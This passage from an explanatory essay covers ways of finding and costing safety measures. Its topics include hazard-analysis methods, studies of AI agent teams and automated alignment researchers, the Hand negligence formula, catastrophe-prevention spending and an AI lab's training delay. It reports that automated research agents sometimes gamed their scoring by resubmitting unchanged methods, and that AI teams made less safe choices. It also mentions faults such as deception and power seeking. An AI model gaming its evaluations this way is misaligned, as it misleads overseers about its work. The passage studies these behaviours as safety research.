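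The differences between the methods are more reliable, because they follow from what people examine when using each one. Haddon's list covers physical and technical protections well, and includes recovery, which people often forget. With STPA, people examine timing, missing information and unclear responsibility. A premortem draws on what staff know about how the hospital really works.

The alert appears under three of the methods, perhaps only because it is obvious. It is valuable because it would catch a missing appointment whatever the cause, including a mistake by the agent, a clerk or software that nobody had thought to examine, much as a hardware interlock protected patients from unknown errors in the Therac-20's software.

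### Borrowing from other fields

Another way to find a measure is to look for people who have already solved a similar problem. The searcher describes the problem in general terms, finds a field that has dealt with it, adapts that field's solution and tests it in the new setting. Testing is easy to skip because a measure that works elsewhere already seems proven.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested borrowed measures in *Aligning AI Teams*. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others could help instead, which they call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the same problem in teams of AI agents, comparing each team with a single agent doing the whole job. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

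In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

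Teams usually made less safe choices than single agents did. With the model Mythos Preview, the program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, a difference of about 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried twelve main changes to the teams, most of them familiar from human workplaces. Making every programmer responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did mutual review, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

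In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. This brought teams close to the single agent's level of safety on every model. Naming a safety lead without the document was the next most reliable change, but its results were uneven on two models.

The combination was also the most reliable change in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, though it only partly closed the gap for one model. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did when an independent ethics lead had authority over the team.

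#### Why a safety lead helps

In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they had discovered this. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage across all the models shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility caused most of the gap. In the news task, however, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

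Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the records of each run to identify the three behaviours. It had access to each run's outcome, so something like hindsight bias could have affected its judgements. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring a quotation from the record for each judgement.

The tests covered only Claude models, and "safer" here means closer to what a single agent would do. A team that catches more sepsis also spends more, and the study doesn't address which balance between detection and spending is best for patients.

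The failures matter as much as the success to anyone searching for mitigations, because group chats, peer review and shared responsibility are common in human teams and would have looked like reasonable safety measures for AI teams. A company that had adopted peer review without testing it would probably have thought it had solved the problem.

The result also supports the hospital's decision to make one person responsible for the whole booking process, provided that person can pause the agent.

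### Proposals from AI models

AI models can produce far more proposals than people can, and they can also find good ones when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to mitigate ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information.

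Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agent used the score to choose its next proposal. A method scored zero unless it improved the model on every test, and the program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

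The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8, to 65% on an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released, after much more training, scored 72%.

#### The comparison with human researchers

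Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and for each fault the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so five would have cost roughly $130 by then, not counting model training. A researcher paid $150 an hour cost $1,200 for eight hours.

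This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents also had about 150 attempts at each fault, compared with about four human ideas. If all the methods were equally good, the top score would still go to an agent 97% of the time by luck. Luck can't explain why the agents' methods worked on the unseen test, but it may exaggerate their lead over the humans.

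Being able to make 150 attempts with little effort is still a practical advantage, because a company that wants to reduce a measurable fault has no reason to limit itself to four ideas.

#### Whether the agents find overlooked measures

The agents mostly improved on ideas that researchers had already published. One technique appeared in 98% of their methods for sycophancy, and another in 95% of their methods for power seeking. Trying a wider range of ideas was not associated with better scores. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference either.

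Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that another AI model rated as sufficiently novel. This raised the novelty scores of the winning methods from about 40 to about 65, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas for sycophancy and power seeking. Scores on the main tests stayed the same or improved. In a broader audit, the novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. People who use AI to look for missed mitigations should therefore probably ask for unfamiliar ones and test them carefully.

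The agents also sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. Better-hidden cheating might have escaped notice.

The method depends on people knowing which fault to measure. If the hospital built a simulated booking system, it could have AI agents try hundreds of designs and count how many urgent appointments each one lost. But people would first have to realise that lost urgent appointments were worth counting.

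#### Judging proposals without a score

Many safety proposals have no score, so somebody has to judge which ones look promising. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether AI models can do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers rated them. The test used 92 pairs in which one researcher had confidently rated one proposal much higher than the other, and models had to pick the higher-rated proposal.

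The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would be right 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points.

The difference compounds when there are many proposals. Suppose a company has eight proposals and picks one through a knockout tournament. A judge who picks the better proposal 60% of the time in each round would choose the best of the eight 22% of the time, compared with 13% for picking at random. A judge who is right 77% of the time would choose it 46% of the time.

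Baig and colleagues reported that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Both problems can be partly fixed. For example, removing the question improved the results on pairs of proposals that shared a question.

The human judgements are also shaky. When the researchers first rated the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident, clear-cut judgements. An experienced researcher may therefore not be a reliable judge of an ordinary pair of proposals either.

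The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes per proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the ratings may not show which ones would have worked.

Models may be better at designing a study than at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

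*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a less favorable result. It gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. However, this is a poor test of whether a model can find neglected ideas, because even an excellent proposal would count as a miss if no researcher had pursued it.

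### Better measures or longer lists

Srinivasan and Chen and their colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a method leads to better measures, because they tested the measures, although only in simulations and on benchmarks. For the premortem, the evidence is a panel's ratings from one small experiment. Prompting people with their objectives also led to more and better options. There is reason to expect broader lists from Haddon's list, the hierarchy of controls and STPA, but these studies don't show that people who use them choose better measures than people who spend the same time thinking without them.

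Researchers could compare the methods directly by giving teams documents from real projects, written before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. Each team would use a different method for the same number of hours. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used could count the feasible measures that the original managers had never considered. Gallop and Bischoff did something similar for a single torpedo.

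The projects should include many that ended well, to avoid selecting on the outcome. Such a test would also show how many useless measures each method produces. If one method gives a hospital 60 ideas and another gives it 15, and each idea takes two hours to assess, the longer list takes an extra 90 hours of staff time. That is worthwhile only if the best measure is among the other 45 and is enough of an improvement to justify the extra time.

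## Working out whether a missed mitigation is worth its cost

Someone who finds a measure still has to work out whether it is worth adopting. Courts have long faced this problem after accidents. A company is negligent if it didn't take reasonable care, so a judge or jury has to decide which precautions reasonable care required.

### Radios on tugboats

In March 1928, the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for ports further north, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only shelter before New York, in good weather. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank.

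Four other tugs had set out that afternoon with three loaded barges each, and all four took shelter behind the breakwater. In the trial court's decision, *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931) concluded from the testimony of three of their captains that radio weather reports had persuaded them to stop. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had brought their own radios, one of them home-made, but neither radio worked properly. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast.

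The tugs' owner argued that it had no duty to provide radios. Coxe disagreed, partly because a witness had testified that 90% of tugs on the coast carried them. The Second Circuit also ruled against the owner on appeal, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), but it viewed the custom differently. Judge Learned Hand pointed out that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left it to their crews. He added that custom would be no defence anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the government broadcast forecasts twice a day.

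Hindsight bias is less of a problem here than in most negligence cases, because the four captains who took shelter made their decisions before the storm. Those decisions were not all independent, however, since two captains said that seeing other tugs head for the breakwater had influenced them.

The barges were also in poor condition, and the court thought sound ones would probably have survived the gale. Either good radios or good barges might have prevented the loss. The value of a precaution depends on which others are already in place, so a radio would have been worth less to an owner whose tugs towed only sound barges.

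### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand explained how to weigh a precaution in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew badly secured the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour in New York harbour. The barge broke loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had left the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

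The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody aboard. Hand wrote that this depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the loss it would cause (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who doesn't take a precaution is negligent if

$$B<P\times L.$$

Hand did not quantify any of these. The burden included more than wages, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in such a busy harbour, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

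Most precautions remove only part of a risk, but the formula, read literally, assumes that they remove all of it. A bargee, for example, would have kept the *Anna C* from sinking but not from breaking loose. We should therefore compare a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents, not with all the harm that might occur.

Suppose a measure costs $2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.7%. It reduces the expected loss from $10 million a year to $7 million. That $3 million reduction exceeds the measure's cost by $1 million a year, so the measure is worth adopting.

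The measure breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, because 0.2% of $1 billion is $2 million. Calculating this figure first helps because a manager who can't say whether the reduction is 0.3 or 0.5 points may still be confident that it is more than 0.2. Accident records won't help much, since even 100 identical plants would average only 1 accident a year without the measure and 0.7 with it. The manager will probably have to rely on equipment tests and near-miss reports.

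A measure can also create a new danger, as reinforced cockpit doors did on Germanwings flight 9525. If this one adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a different accident, which would cost $1.5 billion, the net benefit in millions of dollars is

$$0.003\times1{,}000-0.001\times1{,}500-2=-0.5.$$

The measure now loses $0.5 million a year, although it still prevents more accidents than it causes. To recommend it, an engineer would need to be confident that it adds less than about 0.07 points to the risk of the second accident.

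Managers can also be unsure whether a measure works at all. Leaving aside the side effect, suppose the measure has a 50% chance of working as described and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Its expected saving is then $1.5 million a year, which is less than its cost. But if a trial could show whether it works, the company would adopt it only if it did, and would gain an average of $0.5 million a year. Managers who reject an uncertain measure should therefore ask what it would cost to find out more.

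### Spending to prevent catastrophes

The threat of a lawsuit works poorly against the largest accidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. For a company worth $100 million, avoiding a 1% annual chance of bankruptcy is worth about $1 million a year, only half the cost of the measure in the example. No company could pay for the damage from a nuclear war or a pandemic that killed billions of people, so governments have to fund or require most of the precautions.

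In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government spends far too little on prevention, even by its own standards. They use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety, and count only American lives. Some philosophers instead justify such spending by the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

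They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a 17% chance of catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

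Shulman and Thornley put together a programme from existing proposals, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. Many of these proposals come from government budgets or official commissions, but most have not been adopted. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, or about $1,200 per American.

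The table compares their cautious assumptions with the ones they consider more reasonable. The value of preventing a death comes from the US Department of Transportation, which bases it on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying.

| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
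| Value of preventing one death | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount on future benefits | 7% | 3% |
| Total benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |
| Reduction needed to break even | 0.06 percentage points | 0.025 percentage points |

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. The calculation leaves out the lives saved in other countries and the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

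#### Objections to the probabilities

No catastrophe of this size has ever happened, so the risk estimates are based on judgement rather than observed frequencies. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on AI researchers' answers in one survey. They add that the risk may be lower this decade than later in the century.

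They reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value. This is only partly true of their own calculation. If the risk is a tenth of what they assume and the programme removes the same share of it as in the cautious case, the benefit falls to about $65 billion, far less than the cost. Under the more reasonable assumptions, the programme would be worth twice its cost even at this lower risk.

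The programme's effect is even harder to estimate than the risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the ways the world might turn out, given what we know. They call this a low bar and don't try to prove it. They also note that experts disagree about how the nuclear measures would affect the risk of war.

Shulman and Thornley's argument about pandemics relies less on guesswork. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent about a fifth of them to justify their cost. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable. That seems plausible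 even if one doubts the larger estimates, but it depends on how well vaccines and monitoring would work against a new disease.

This argument applies to most of the spending, because pandemic measures make up about 94% of the itemised costs. AI safety and governance account for about 3%, or $10 billion, although AI makes up more than half of the assumed risk. Even on the cautious assumptions, the AI spending would break even if it had a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The programme's average return is therefore a poor guide to the return on each part, and a government should test each measure separately, as Congress could have done for each railway line before requiring automatic braking.

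### Measures that keep choices open

Some measures, like the trial of the uncertain safety measure, are valuable mainly because they help people make a better decision later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend this approach to transformative AI, AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate competently if it becomes clear that regulation is needed.

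The case for preparing early rests on four assumptions: transformative AI could arrive within ten years, nobody knows what its risks and benefits will be, governments will eventually have to oversee it, and preparing to do so takes years. If these are right, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late to act well. Proposed preparations include requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, setting security standards and hiring more experts.

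Most of these mitigations would cost companies little. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could pass a new law.

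#### What critics could say

The argument is weakest on cost. Winter and Bullock say that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping their options open, and that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over. But that depends on the size of the effect. To be worth its cost, a $10 billion project with a 5% chance of success has to do at least $200 billion of good when it succeeds, and one that helps a regulator respond a day sooner might not. Experts are also scarce, so a government that hires them for one project can't use them on another.

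Critics of overregulation could object that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, but reply that their proposals mostly provide information and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because governments could abuse them.

Whether emergency preparations are worth their cost depends partly on how likely the government is to use them well and how much they raise the chance of a needless rule. Suppose the preparations cost $1 billion, and there is a 10% chance of an emergency in which using them well would prevent $60 billion of harm. If the government has a 50% chance of using them well, their expected benefit is $3 billion, or $2 billion after subtracting their cost. But they would do more harm than good if they also raised the chance of a needless rule costing $100 billion by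 more than 2 percentage points.

People who favour stricter rules worry instead that the government will prepare and then not act, as the US railway regulator did when it supported automatic braking for years without requiring it. Winter and Bullock answer that stricter laws, such as a treaty banning frontier AI development, have no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want them should support these preparations in the meantime.

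A slowdown also may not need years of preparation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require companies to slow down, even with little time to set up the rules, but that preparation could make the slowdown more effective and less costly.

### A six-week delay in training

A company can gain much less from adopting a feasible measure than the headline suggests. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

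The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and can use what it learns when pretraining begins. Amodei expects this to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

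Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up as progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A short wait can achieve more than a single longer delay because it applies to every new model.

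#### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

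These changes could be worth far more than a few days. If a theft would do $50 billion of damage and the changes made it one percentage point less likely, they would be worth $500 million, even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. But Anthropic might have made some of these changes without delaying the model, so only the rest should count as a benefit of the delay.

The estimate also doesn't cover how other companies and governments respond. Competitors might follow Anthropic's example or use the time to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown across the US industry would reduce the country's lead less than many people think, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. That argument is less reassuring for a company that slows down alone, since its American competitors can keep going.

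How much the delay matters also depends on how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement, to make the risk from superintelligence very small. Two or three days would contribute almost nothing to that, but six weeks could still be enough to fix a particular security problem before a more dangerous model exists.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's delay was worthwhile. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when its precautions are good enough. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to go public, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Its effect on safety is harder to verify. Anthropic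 could give better evidence by publishing which security and alignment tests it failed in November and passed in January.
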